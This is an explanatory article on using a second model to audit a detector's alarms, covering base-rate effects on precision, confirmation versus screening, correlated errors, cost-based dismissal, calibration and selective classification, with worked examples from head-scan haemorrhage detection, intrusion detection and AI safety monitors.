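# Using AI to find another AI model's false alarms by auditing its predictions

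## Detectors, false alarms and what it means to audit a prediction

A detector is a model that examines cases one at a time and marks each as positive or negative. A case may be a head scan that could show a haemorrhage, software that could contain a security flaw, or the log of an AI agent that could have broken its instructions. A positive mark is an alarm. When the thing sought is rare, most alarms can be false even though the detector is accurate by the usual measures, and the people who check them spend most of their time on cases with nothing in them. One response is to audit the detector's individual predictions, which means using a second analysis, usually by another AI model, to judge which are wrong.

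### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

Most detectors compute a score for each case, such as a number between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold above which a case raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the real positives but also flags more harmless cases. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), a paper on software that watches computer systems for intruders, describes the two extremes. A detector that calls every event an intrusion finds all the intrusions but also flags every harmless event, while one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but finds no intrusions. Moving the threshold between these extremes trades one kind of error for the other, but it does not make the detector any better at telling real positives from harmless cases.

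Each prediction has one of four outcomes when compared with the ground truth, which is the correct answer from expert labels, later outcomes or a decisive test. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial detector with the labels of two senior neuroradiologists on 844 head scans from a Danish hospital's emergency department. Of the 63 scans that showed a haemorrhage, the detector flagged 55 (true alarms) and did not flag 8 (missed cases). Of the 781 scans without one, it flagged 203 (false alarms) and did not flag 578 (correct negatives).

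Readers often confuse two rates calculated from those 203 false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of the 781 scans without a haemorrhage that set off the detector, which was 26%. The other rate is the share of the 258 alarms that were false, which was 79%, so a radiologist who opened an alarm had about a four in five chance of finding no haemorrhage. The remaining 21% of alarms were true, and this share is the detector's precision. Its sensitivity, the share of real haemorrhages that raised an alarm, was 87%.

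Writers have used "false alarm rate" for both fractions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, points out that Axelsson uses it for the false positive rate. In meteorology, *False alarms and close calls* used it for the share of US tornado warnings that no tornado followed, which was 0.76 in 2003. A later correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), replaced "rate" with "ratio" and reported that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals had used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

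The two numbers can differ greatly. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reproduces a set of forecasts that Finley made in 1884. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72% were false alarms, but those 72 errors were only 2.6% of the 2,752 occasions on which no tornado occurred. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

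### Why a low base rate produces false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 cases, of which 1% are really positive (the base rate). It has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Really positive (1,000) | Really negative (99,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm (5,850)** | 900 true alarms | 4,950 false alarms |
| **No alarm (94,150)** | 100 missed cases | 94,050 correct negatives |

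Only 900 of the 5,850 alarms are true, a precision of 15.4%. Precision is low because the two groups differ so much in size that 5% of the 99,000 gives 4,950 false alarms, far more than the 900 true alarms from 90% of the 1,000.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any detector. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

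Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds before the alarm, *b* / (1 − *b*), multiplied by *s* / *f*, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. In the example the likelihood ratio is 18, which is substantial evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 99, so an alarm raises them only to 2 to 11. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 99, which at 90% sensitivity requires a false positive rate below about 0.9%.

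The same detector looks very different when the base rate changes:

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 88.5% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

As positives become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly moves. Precision collapses because the true alarms disappear.

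The sensitivity and false positive rate in the example are realistic for haemorrhage detectors. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of commercial systems and found a sensitivity of 89.9% and a false positive rate of 4.9%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found 90.7% and 4.2% for detectors approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

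A base rate of 1% is low for head scans. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports haemorrhages in 6.5% of emergency scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans at Stanford's hospital. Precision is much higher where haemorrhages are more common. Alhasan and colleagues calculate a precision of roughly 50% to 61% in emergency departments that scan all comers, and of more than 85% in high-risk groups where over a third of patients have a haemorrhage.

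Computer security is at the other end. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms.

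Published accuracy figures often leave out precision. A common summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate across all thresholds, so AUC does not depend on the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that precision-based summaries depend on the base rate while ROC summaries do not. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which applies the base-rate argument to tools that flag defendants as likely to commit violence, notes that the major validation studies of pretrial tools typically report AUC and rarely report precision at the threshold in use.

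A low base rate sometimes explains only part of a detector's false alarms. The FDA cleared the Danish detector based on a reported sensitivity of 89.9% and a false positive rate of 5.7%. With those figures and the hospital's base rate of 7.5%, about 56% of its alarms would have been true. The actual share was 21%, because the false positive rate on the hospital's scans was 26%. Antulov and colleagues suggest that the patients' age contributed, since calcium deposits that resemble blood on a scan become more common with age. Their study covers one hospital, one scanner and a 2021 version of the product, and the maker reports better figures for a later version.

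### Auditing a prediction

When the neuroradiologists went back over the 203 Danish false alarms, they attributed three quarters of them to recurring causes: 71 to thickening of the membrane around the brain, 58 to calcium deposits in the choroid plexus (the tissue that produces the brain's fluid) and 24 to tumours or the after-effects of surgery. In computer security, Erbacher argues that false positives are numerous enough to deserve the same deep analysis as true positives.

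An audit is a second look of this kind at a single prediction. It takes the case, the detector's prediction and perhaps further evidence, and returns a verdict on whether the prediction is right. *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) defines the core of this as a function that takes the case and the prediction and returns 1 if the prediction appears wrong and 0 if it appears right. The function has no separate input for new evidence, which some of the auditors in later sections depend on.

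Calling a yes-or-no detector's alarm wrong means calling the case negative, so the auditor is classifying the case again. But it starts from a different mix of cases. In the example, 15.4% of the 5,850 alarms are really positive, compared with 1% of the full set, so positives and negatives are much less unbalanced for the auditor than they were for the detector. The auditor's task may also be harder, because the remaining negatives resemble positives closely enough that the detector misclassified them. An auditor's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on alarms.

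The audit of an alarm has four possible outcomes of its own:

| | Auditor marks the alarm as right | Auditor marks the alarm as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **True alarm (900 in the example)** | True alarm kept | Wrong dismissal |
| **False alarm (4,950 in the example)** | Shared error | False alarm caught |

If the auditor wrongly dismisses an alarm, it can remove a real haemorrhage from the queue. If it makes the same error as the detector, the false alarm remains and two analyses now appear to support it. Fang, Johnston and colleagues warn that such agreement could give clinicians false confidence. An auditor that examines only alarms also cannot recover the 100 missed cases, which are among the 94,150 that raised no alarm.

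Some papers use "false alarm" for a mistake by the auditor. In the Stanford system built by Fang, Johnston and colleagues, five separately trained models examine each scan, and the system flags the detector's prediction as doubtful when too few of them agree with it. Their paper calls a flag on a correct prediction a "false alarm", and Johnsen and colleagues use the term in the same way. Below, a false alarm is always an error by the detector, and an auditor that marks a true alarm as false has made a wrong dismissal. The harm from a wrong dismissal depends on what happens to flagged scans. The Stanford system sends them to a radiologist for an ordinary full reading, so a mistaken flag wastes some reading time. If the system deleted flagged alarms instead, the same mistake could lead to a missed diagnosis.

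An auditor can use several sources of information. The detector's score measures its confidence in its answer, and low confidence may indicate an error. A model trained on the detector's past mistakes can recognise similar cases. Disagreement between the detector and other models on the same case is also a reason for doubt. New evidence, such as a second scan or a test that runs the suspect code, can settle a question that the detector's input left open.

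### Retraining, ensembling and drift monitoring

Retraining also uses a detector's mistakes, but unlike an audit, it changes the detector and so affects every later prediction. *Can you build a machine learning model to monitor another model?* (2021), a post by Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, argues against auditing. It says that a second model will learn nothing from the detector's errors if they have no pattern, and that if they do have one, a better version of the detector could learn it, so the owner should retrain. The argument is sound where both models have the same inputs and the owner is free to retrain. A hospital that has bought a closed commercial product cannot retrain it, and Evidently AI accepts that case as an exception. The argument also does not apply when the auditor has evidence that the detector never had.

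Ensembling combines several models into one better detector, for instance by averaging their scores. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form, the deep ensemble, in which several models share one architecture but each starts its training from a different random point. Disagreement among the models can also be used to measure uncertainty, though nearly all such methods need access to the inside of the product. The Stanford auditor also consists of five models, but it keeps the detector's prediction intact and reports how many of the five agree with it. The distinction between auditing and ensembling is thin, because if software deletes every alarm the auditor rejects, the detector and auditor together behave as a single new detector with its own sensitivity and false positive rate. Recording their verdicts separately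 is still useful because it shows which of the two made a given error.

Drift monitoring follows a system's behaviour over time to find out whether changes in patients, equipment or users have made it worse. It is one kind of post-deployment monitoring, a field whose practices and open problems the US standards agency NIST (2026) has collected from three workshops and a literature review. Drift monitoring could show that the example detector's precision has held steady at 15.4% for a year, but it could not identify which 900 of the 5,850 alarms to act on. Audit verdicts can help with drift monitoring. Fang, Johnston and colleagues propose tracking the level of agreement between their five models and the detector by day, week or month, because a shift may be an early sign that the detector's performance has changed.

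## What a second check does to false alarms and to missed cases

An owner who adds an auditor to a detector must decide which cases the auditor examines. In confirmation, the auditor examines only the detector's alarms, and an alarm stands only if the auditor agrees with it. In screening, the auditor examines the cases where the detector raised no alarm, so either one can raise an alarm. Doctors have long combined diagnostic tests in the same two ways. Confirmation is usually called the AND rule or "believe the negative", and screening is called the OR rule or "believe the positive" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

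The two policies behave differently in the earlier example, where 1,000 of the 100,000 cases are really positive. Suppose an auditor gives a positive verdict on 95% of real positives and 10% of real negatives, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. Confirmation then keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 90% of the false ones.

| | Detector alone | Confirmation | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
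| True alarms | 900 | 855 | 995 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 495 | 14,355 |
| Real positives without a final alarm | 100 | 145 | 5 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 63.3% | 6.5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| Cases the auditor examines | none | 5,850 | 94,150 |

Confirmation quadruples precision but wrongly dismisses 45 real cases. Screening finds 95 of the 100 missed cases but adds 9,405 false alarms, because the auditor can now make mistakes on 94,050 harmless cases. It also requires about 16 times as many audits as confirmation.

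### Why confirmation cannot recover a missed case

Confirmation can only remove alarms, so it can never raise sensitivity. A perfect auditor would leave sensitivity at 90%, and each real positive that an auditor wrongly dismisses lowers it. The auditor never sees the 100 missed cases, so its skill makes no difference to them. Screening can only add alarms, so it can never lower sensitivity or remove a false alarm.

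An owner who controls the detector's threshold can partly get around this limit. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for tropical diseases, describes how HIV programmes do it. They start with a highly sensitive test, then check the positives with a highly specific one. The second test can be expensive because few people need it. Suppose the owner of the example detector lowers its threshold until it catches 97% of real positives and flags 15% of harmless cases. With 14,850 false alarms, the detector would be unusable alone. After the same audit, about 922 true alarms and 1,485 false ones remain. Together, the detector and audit catch 92% of real positives, more than the original detector caught alone, with less than a third of its false alarms. But the auditor has to examine 15,820 alarms instead of 5,850.

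Medical data show the same trade-off. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions*, a study of tests for Chagas disease in pregnant women in Colombia, calculated how pairs of tests would perform under each policy. Sensitivity ranged from 86.1% to 96.2% under confirmation and from 92.4% to 98.7% under screening. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the tests clear, was at least 99.7% under confirmation and as low as 97.5% under screening.

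*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both policies on monitors that flag unsafe requests to AI models that take images and text. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state as it processes a request. The auditor was a separate pass in which the model judged the request against a safety rubric. Confirmation cut the false positive rate to between 0% and 1.1% in all four comparisons, but it always caught fewer unsafe requests than the probe alone. In one comparison, the share caught fell from 34.9% to 4.2%.

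Screening in that comparison caught 20.6%, also fewer than the probe alone. The argument above rules this out only when thresholds stay fixed, and the researchers set new ones for each policy to keep false alarms within a 5% limit. Because both layers could raise alarms, each had to be stricter. Screening also sent 90% to 93% of the requests on to the slower auditor, so it saved little time.

### Multiplying the rates

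As before, *s* and *f* are the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate. Write *t* and *k* for the shares of real positives and real negatives on which the auditor gives a positive verdict. A real positive survives confirmation if the detector flags it and the auditor then agrees. The probability of both is *s* multiplied by the probability that the auditor agrees, given that the case is positive and the detector flagged it. If the two layers err independently once the truth is fixed, the detector's verdict carries no extra information about the auditor's, and that second probability is simply *t*. The same reasoning applies to real negatives, so under confirmation:

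combined sensitivity = *s* × *t* = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

combined false positive rate = *f* × *k* = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Under screening, the chances of raising no alarm multiply. The combined sensitivity is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*), or 0.995, and the combined false positive rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *k*), or 0.145. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these formulas for any number of tests. It also shows that running the second test only where it can change the result takes less work than running both tests on everyone and gives the same error rates.

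Likelihood ratios make the gain in precision easier to see. The detector's ratio is *s* / *f* = 18 and the auditor's is *t* / *k* = 9.5. Under independence, the two multiply to 171. The odds that a case is positive start at 1 to 99 and rise to 171 to 99 after both layers flag it, a probability of 63.3%.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, apply this to automated tests of whether an attack can make a chatbot produce harmful output. They assume a crude scorer that flags 90% of successful attacks but also 30% of failed ones, often because a refusal quotes the harmful phrase. If 5% of attacks succeed, only 14% of the scorer's alarms are true. Adding a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10% raises that share to 57%. Per 1,000 attacks, the judge would remove about 256 of the 285 false alarms, but also about 7 of the 45 successful attacks the scorer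 had flagged. These figures are calculated from assumed rates, not measured in a trial.

The best-known use of the rule comes from computer vision. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that ran a series of classifiers over small windows of an image and dropped a window as soon as one classifier rejected it. The early stages needed little computation and rejected most windows, so the slower stages ran on few of them. Each stage in such a cascade can be weak on its own. Ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of other windows will together pass about 90% of faces and only 6 in a million other windows, if the rates hold at every stage. Viola and Jones trained the later stages on windows that the earlier ones had wrongly passed, which made the rates more likely to hold from stage to stage.

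### When the auditor repeats the detector's errors

Independence is a strong assumption, since two models may both misclassify the same calcium deposit as blood. The product rule then fails because *k* describes real negatives in general, not the ones the detector wrongly flagged.

A simple way to model this is to let the auditor repeat the detector's verdict on a share *r* of its false alarms and judge the rest independently. It keeps every false alarm that it repeats and a share *k* of the others:

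share of false alarms kept = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *k*

If *r* is one half, the auditor keeps 2,475 false alarms because it repeats the first model's mistakes. It keeps another 247.5 of the remaining half through its own errors, for a total of about 2,723. Precision is 23.9%, compared with 63.3% if the two models' errors were independent.

| Share of false alarms repeated | False alarms left | True alarms left | Precision |
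|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 855 | 63.3% |
| 10% | 941 | 855 | 47.6% |
| 25% | 1,609 | 855 | 34.7% |
| 50% | 2,723 | 855 | 23.9% |
| 100% | 4,950 | 855 | 14.7% |

If the auditor repeats a quarter of the false alarms, the audit loses more than half of its gain in precision. If it repeats all of them, *k* drops out of the formula and the audit removes no false alarms. Precision is then slightly below the 15.4% without an audit, because the auditor still dismisses 45 true alarms.

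Noumi and colleagues use the same kind of mixing parameter and conclude that at full repetition the auditor's likelihood ratio falls to exactly 1, so the second layer adds nothing. This is correct if the auditor also copies the detector on true alarms. If it copies only the errors, the ratio is 0.95 and the audit does harm. In both cases, they are right that two prompts to the same underlying model are a poor substitute for an auditor from another provider or one that uses a different kind of evidence. How often real models share errors has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

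Even repeating a medical test can produce errors this closely related. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed 1,309 patients who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test raised 129 false alarms among the 1,299 patients without cancer, and the repeat raised 63 of them again. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 would have come up twice. In terms of the formula, the repeat copied a little under half of the first test's false alarms, which is close to the middle of the table. Confirmation would have raised precision from 6.5% to 11.3% but lost one of the nine cancers that the first test found. Screening would have added 48 false alarms and no cancers, because both tests missed the same one. With only ten cancers in the data, the effect on sensitivity is very uncertain.

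Statisticians often express shared errors as a covariance, which measures how much more often two tests err together than chance would predict. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, adds one such term to the product for real positives and another to the product for real negatives. The two terms have opposite effects when a second test must confirm an alarm. Agreement on real positives means fewer wrong dismissals, while agreement on real negatives leaves more false alarms. Böttcher and colleagues found the helpful kind of agreement among nine COVID-19 antibody tests. On infected people, two tests were both positive an average of 1.42 times as often as independence would predict.

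Böttcher and colleagues show that, even if nothing is known about how the errors relate, sensitivity under confirmation must lie between *s* + *t* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *s* and *t*. In the example, that is between 85% and 90%. The false positive rate can be anywhere from zero to 5%, so none of the 4,950 false alarms might remain, or all of them. Each layer's separate accuracy is therefore enough to estimate roughly how many more cases will be missed because of an audit, but it gives almost no indication of how many false alarms the audit will remove. The owner has to measure that on the detector's own alarms.

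### When to dismiss an alarm

An auditor's verdict does not have to lead to a dismissal. The owner can use it to put alarms in order of urgency, and then a mistake only delays a true alarm. Dismissal saves more work but risks more, and whether it pays depends on two costs. Let *h* be the cost of handling a false alarm, such as a reviewer's time, and *w* the net loss from a wrong dismissal, meaning the harm from missing the case less the handling that the dismissal saved. If a share *q* of the alarms that the auditor rejects are true, dismissing them pays when

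*q* × *w* < (1 − *q*) × *h*, or equivalently *w* / *h* < (1 − *q*) / *q*

In the independent example, the auditor rejects 4,500 alarms, of which 45 are true and 4,455 are false. Dismissing them is worthwhile only if missing a true alarm is less than 99 times as bad as handling a false one.

This rule follows from a standard result in decision theory. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with the single-case version, which treats a case as positive when its probability of being positive exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. For alarms, this means dismissing any whose probability of being true is below *h* / (*h* + *w*). The threshold can differ from case to case, so a hospital could require stronger grounds to dismiss an alarm when a missed bleed would be especially dangerous for the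 patient. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) reaches an equivalent condition on the likelihood ratio for choosing a blood test's cut-off.

In the example, the detector's alarm multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 18. The auditor rejects 5% of true alarms and 90% of false ones, so its rejection divides those odds by 18. A case whose alarm was rejected therefore has the same 1% chance of being positive as a case that nobody has examined. An owner who would not pay to check random cases has no reason to pay to check rejected alarms.

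The limit of 99 is specific to this mix of cases and is not a fixed property of the auditor. At a base rate of 10%, the same two models would reject 4,500 alarms, 450 of them true, and the limit would fall to 9. The limit also falls when the two models make the same errors. If the auditor repeats half of the false alarms, it removes only about 2,228 of them while still wrongly dismissing 45 true ones, and the limit is 49.5.

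Errors do little harm in spam detection. Suppose the example detector flags spam comments on a website, a moderator needs one minute to check each flagged comment, and a spam comment that stays up does harm worth ten minutes of the moderator's time. Dismissing the 4,500 rejected alarms saves 4,500 minutes of checking, and the 45 spam comments among them do harm worth 450 minutes. Dismissal would still save more time than the missed spam is worth if the auditor wrongly agreed with half of the detector's false alarms.

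The answer for cancer is less clear. *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2013) estimates how much more detecting a breast cancer is worth than correctly clearing a healthy woman. It infers this ratio from how radiologists trade missed cancers against false alarms, assuming that their trade-off gives the best expected result. The estimates range from 66 to 227 depending on the method, and the paper argues for 162. At 162, the 45 wrong dismissals would do as much harm as handling 7,290 false alarms. That is more than the 4,455 the audit removes, so keeping every alarm would be better. At 66, the harm would equal that of handling 2,970 false alarms, so dismissing alarms would do more good than harm.

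Dutch practice implies a lower ratio still. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 radiologists scored mammograms during their normal work and flagged 2.26% of readings as abnormal. The researchers predict that flagging half a percentage point fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 readings, and flagging half a point more would find 0.14 more. That is about 18 false alarms avoided for each extra cancer missed, or 35 added for each extra cancer found. They consider the current threshold close to the best balance, which amounts to valuing a detected cancer at between 18 and 35 false alarms. By that standard, the example auditor could dismiss alarms. The researchers also cite two US studies that put the best recall rate far above the Dutch rate, at 12% to 14% and at 7% to 9%, so even experts on the same disease disagree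 about how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case.

One way to make dismissing alarms safer is to require a second check to agree. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang et al., 2026) tested this on alarms in simulated water networks, where the cause could be a cyberattack, a physical fault, a harmless change in demand or a broken sensor. A fast model judged each alarm, and the system accepted a verdict of "harmless change" or "broken sensor" only if a set of hand-written rules agreed. Everything else went to a slower language model. With this requirement, the fast model settled 29% of alarms instead of 45%, but the number of real physical faults it wrongly dismissed fell from 8.4 to 1.9 per test set.

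The safeguard worked less well on kinds of event that the researchers had not used to design the system. In that test, the fast model and the rules agreed to dismiss 76 alarms, of which 21 were attacks and 10 were pump failures. At that error rate, dismissing alarms would be worthwhile only if missing a real event were less than about one and a half times as bad as handling a harmless alarm. Half of the test alarms were real events, and the limit would be higher where real events are rarer. The slower model would have missed many of the same attacks. Its verdicts called for action on 20 of the 50 attacks in the test when it worked alone, compared with 15 when the fast model and the rules dismissed some alarms first.

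## Judging a prediction by the model's own confidence

The detector's own score is the easiest evidence to get about an alarm. Wrong predictions tend to have lower scores than right ones, so an owner can send low-scoring alarms to a reviewer, or dismiss them, without building or buying an auditor. The main methods for doing this were developed between 1970 and 2017. Later work on how well scores identify errors has found them hard to outperform, but also limited in a way that matters for false alarms.

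### The reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs a smaller amount *d*, such as the price of a human check. If the classifier's most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The classifier should therefore decline when

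1 − *p* > *d*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *d*

With *d* = 0.1, it answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. The previous section's rule for dismissing alarms has the same structure, but assigns different losses to the two kinds of error.

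Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate without labeling any cases. Each small tightening of the threshold rejects cases whose chance of error equals the threshold, so the error rate falls by the rise in the rejection rate times the threshold. This works only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A detector would then have one confidence threshold for alarms and another for negatives.

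Most modern detectors are neural networks, which do not produce probabilities directly. A network computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax probability. With only two classes, the formula reduces to *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* is now the difference between the two logits.

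*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether a model's confidence separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. The measure was the AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The result was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for photographs in ten classes, 87% for photographs in 100 classes and 82% for film reviews classified as positive or negative.

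The same number was misleading as a probability. The average confidence on wrong answers was 86% for the digits and 74% for the film reviews, and the digit classifier gave random noise a confidence of 91%. A low base rate also lowers precision here, as it does for the detector itself. Only 5% of the predictions on the ten-class photographs were wrong, and a precision-based summary of how well the score found those errors was 43%, despite the AUC of 93%.

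### Calibration changes the numbers but not the order

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the prediction is right, so that 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error. It sorts the *n* predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size *n*ᵦ:

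calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports calibration errors of 4% to 10% for most of the networks tested, while older and smaller networks had been better calibrated. Its remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number *T*, chosen using labelled cases held back from training. This cut the error of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no models, replaces the logit *z* with *az* + *b* and fits both *a* and *b*.

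Neither method changes which alarms look most doubtful. Suppose two alarms have logits of 3 and 1, which give scores of 95% and 73%. With *T* = 2 the scores become 82% and 62%, so the first alarm still ranks above the second. The ranking stays the same for any positive *T* or *a*, because a larger logit always produces a larger score.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) state in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration cannot help select the correct predictions if it preserves the order of the scores, because the same cases are then accepted at any given acceptance rate. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are three or more classes. For example, a case with logits of 2, 1 and −5 has a top probability of 73%, and one with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 79%. At *T* = 4 these become 51% and 45%, which reverses their order. Rabanser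 and Papernot describe the benefit of such reordering as small, and a yes-or-no detector cannot benefit because it has only two classes.

Calibration is still useful for deciding where to draw the line. Suppose the example detector raises an alarm at any score above 0.5, and its 5,850 alarms have these scores:

| Score | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 450 | 52.6% |
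| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 1,200 | 17.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 150 | 3,300 | 4.3% |

The detector is overconfident, since barely half of the alarms it scores above 0.9 are true. Temperature scaling could not correct this, because dividing a positive logit by *T* leaves it positive, which keeps the score above 0.5. Platt scaling could correct it, because the offset *b* can shift all the logits down.

With corrected probabilities, the owner can apply the previous section's rule for dismissing alarms. If a wrong dismissal does 20 times as much harm as handling a false alarm, the owner should dismiss alarms with less than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being true. The 3,450 alarms in the bottom row fall below that limit and should be dismissed, but an owner who read their scores as probabilities of 50% to 70% would keep them all.

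### Selective classification

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the reject option to neural networks. A selective classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". Two numbers describe it:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

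Geifman and El-Yaniv also showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability. Their algorithm tries different thresholds on a labelled sample. For each one, it calculates the highest true error rate that is plausible given the errors in the sample, and it looks for the lowest threshold at which this rate meets the target. On the ten-class photographs, with a target of 1%, the network answered 79% of new cases and its actual error rate was 0.92%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network could answer almost 60% of cases with an error rate of 2% guaranteed with 99.9% probability. An answer counted as correct there if the right class was among the network's top five.

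The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled sample. Rabanser and Papernot compared actual selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. The actual classifiers fell further short of the ideal as the test data moved further from the training data, and a cancer detector also fell short on tissue images from a different hospital.

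For a detector of rare positives, the useful curve covers only the alarms, because at a base rate of 1% a model that never raises an alarm would meet a 1% target. For the example detector, the curve has these points:

| Keep alarms scoring above | Coverage of alarms | Share of kept alarms that are false | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 84.6% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 68.8% | 75% | 1.7% |
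| 0.9 | 16% | 47.4% | 50% | 0.45% |

### Why a filter on the score is another threshold

The last two columns of the table describe a filter applied to alarms, but they would be the same for a detector with a higher threshold and no filter. This is the main objection to auditing alarms by confidence alone, and it has four steps:

1. Every alarm has already passed a threshold on the score, which is 0.5 in the example.
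2. If a higher score always means a likelier positive, the best filter that uses only the score keeps the alarms above some second threshold, such as 0.9.
3. The alarms that pass both thresholds are exactly those that the detector would have raised with a single threshold of 0.9.
4. The filter therefore moves the detector to another point on its existing trade-off curve, and cannot improve the curve.

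In the previous section, an auditor with independent errors left 495 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 45 true ones. In this example, the score filter has to dismiss 400 true alarms to leave about as few false ones, 450. If a haemorrhage and a calcium deposit both score 0.93, any filter on the score will keep both or dismiss both, whereas an auditor with other information may be able to tell them apart.

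The second step assumes that a higher score means a positive is more likely. Suppose metal implants produce streaks on some scans, and the detector gives these streaks extremely high scores. Suppose also that 320 of the 950 alarms above 0.9 score above 0.98, and only 20 of those 320 are true. A filter that dismisses everything below 0.9 or above 0.98 leaves 480 true alarms and 150 false ones, a precision of 76%. A single threshold can't dismiss both ranges, so here a filter on the score does improve the curve. But the owner needs labelled alarms to discover the pattern, and recalibration that preserves the order of the scores would not reveal it.

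The assumption that a more confident answer is more likely to be correct can fail in real models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same language model with its reasoning mode on and off. The model tended to assign higher probability to the text of correct answers when reasoning was off, but to the text of wrong answers when it was on. An owner who kept favoring high-probability answers after turning reasoning on would have kept the worse answers and rejected the better ones.

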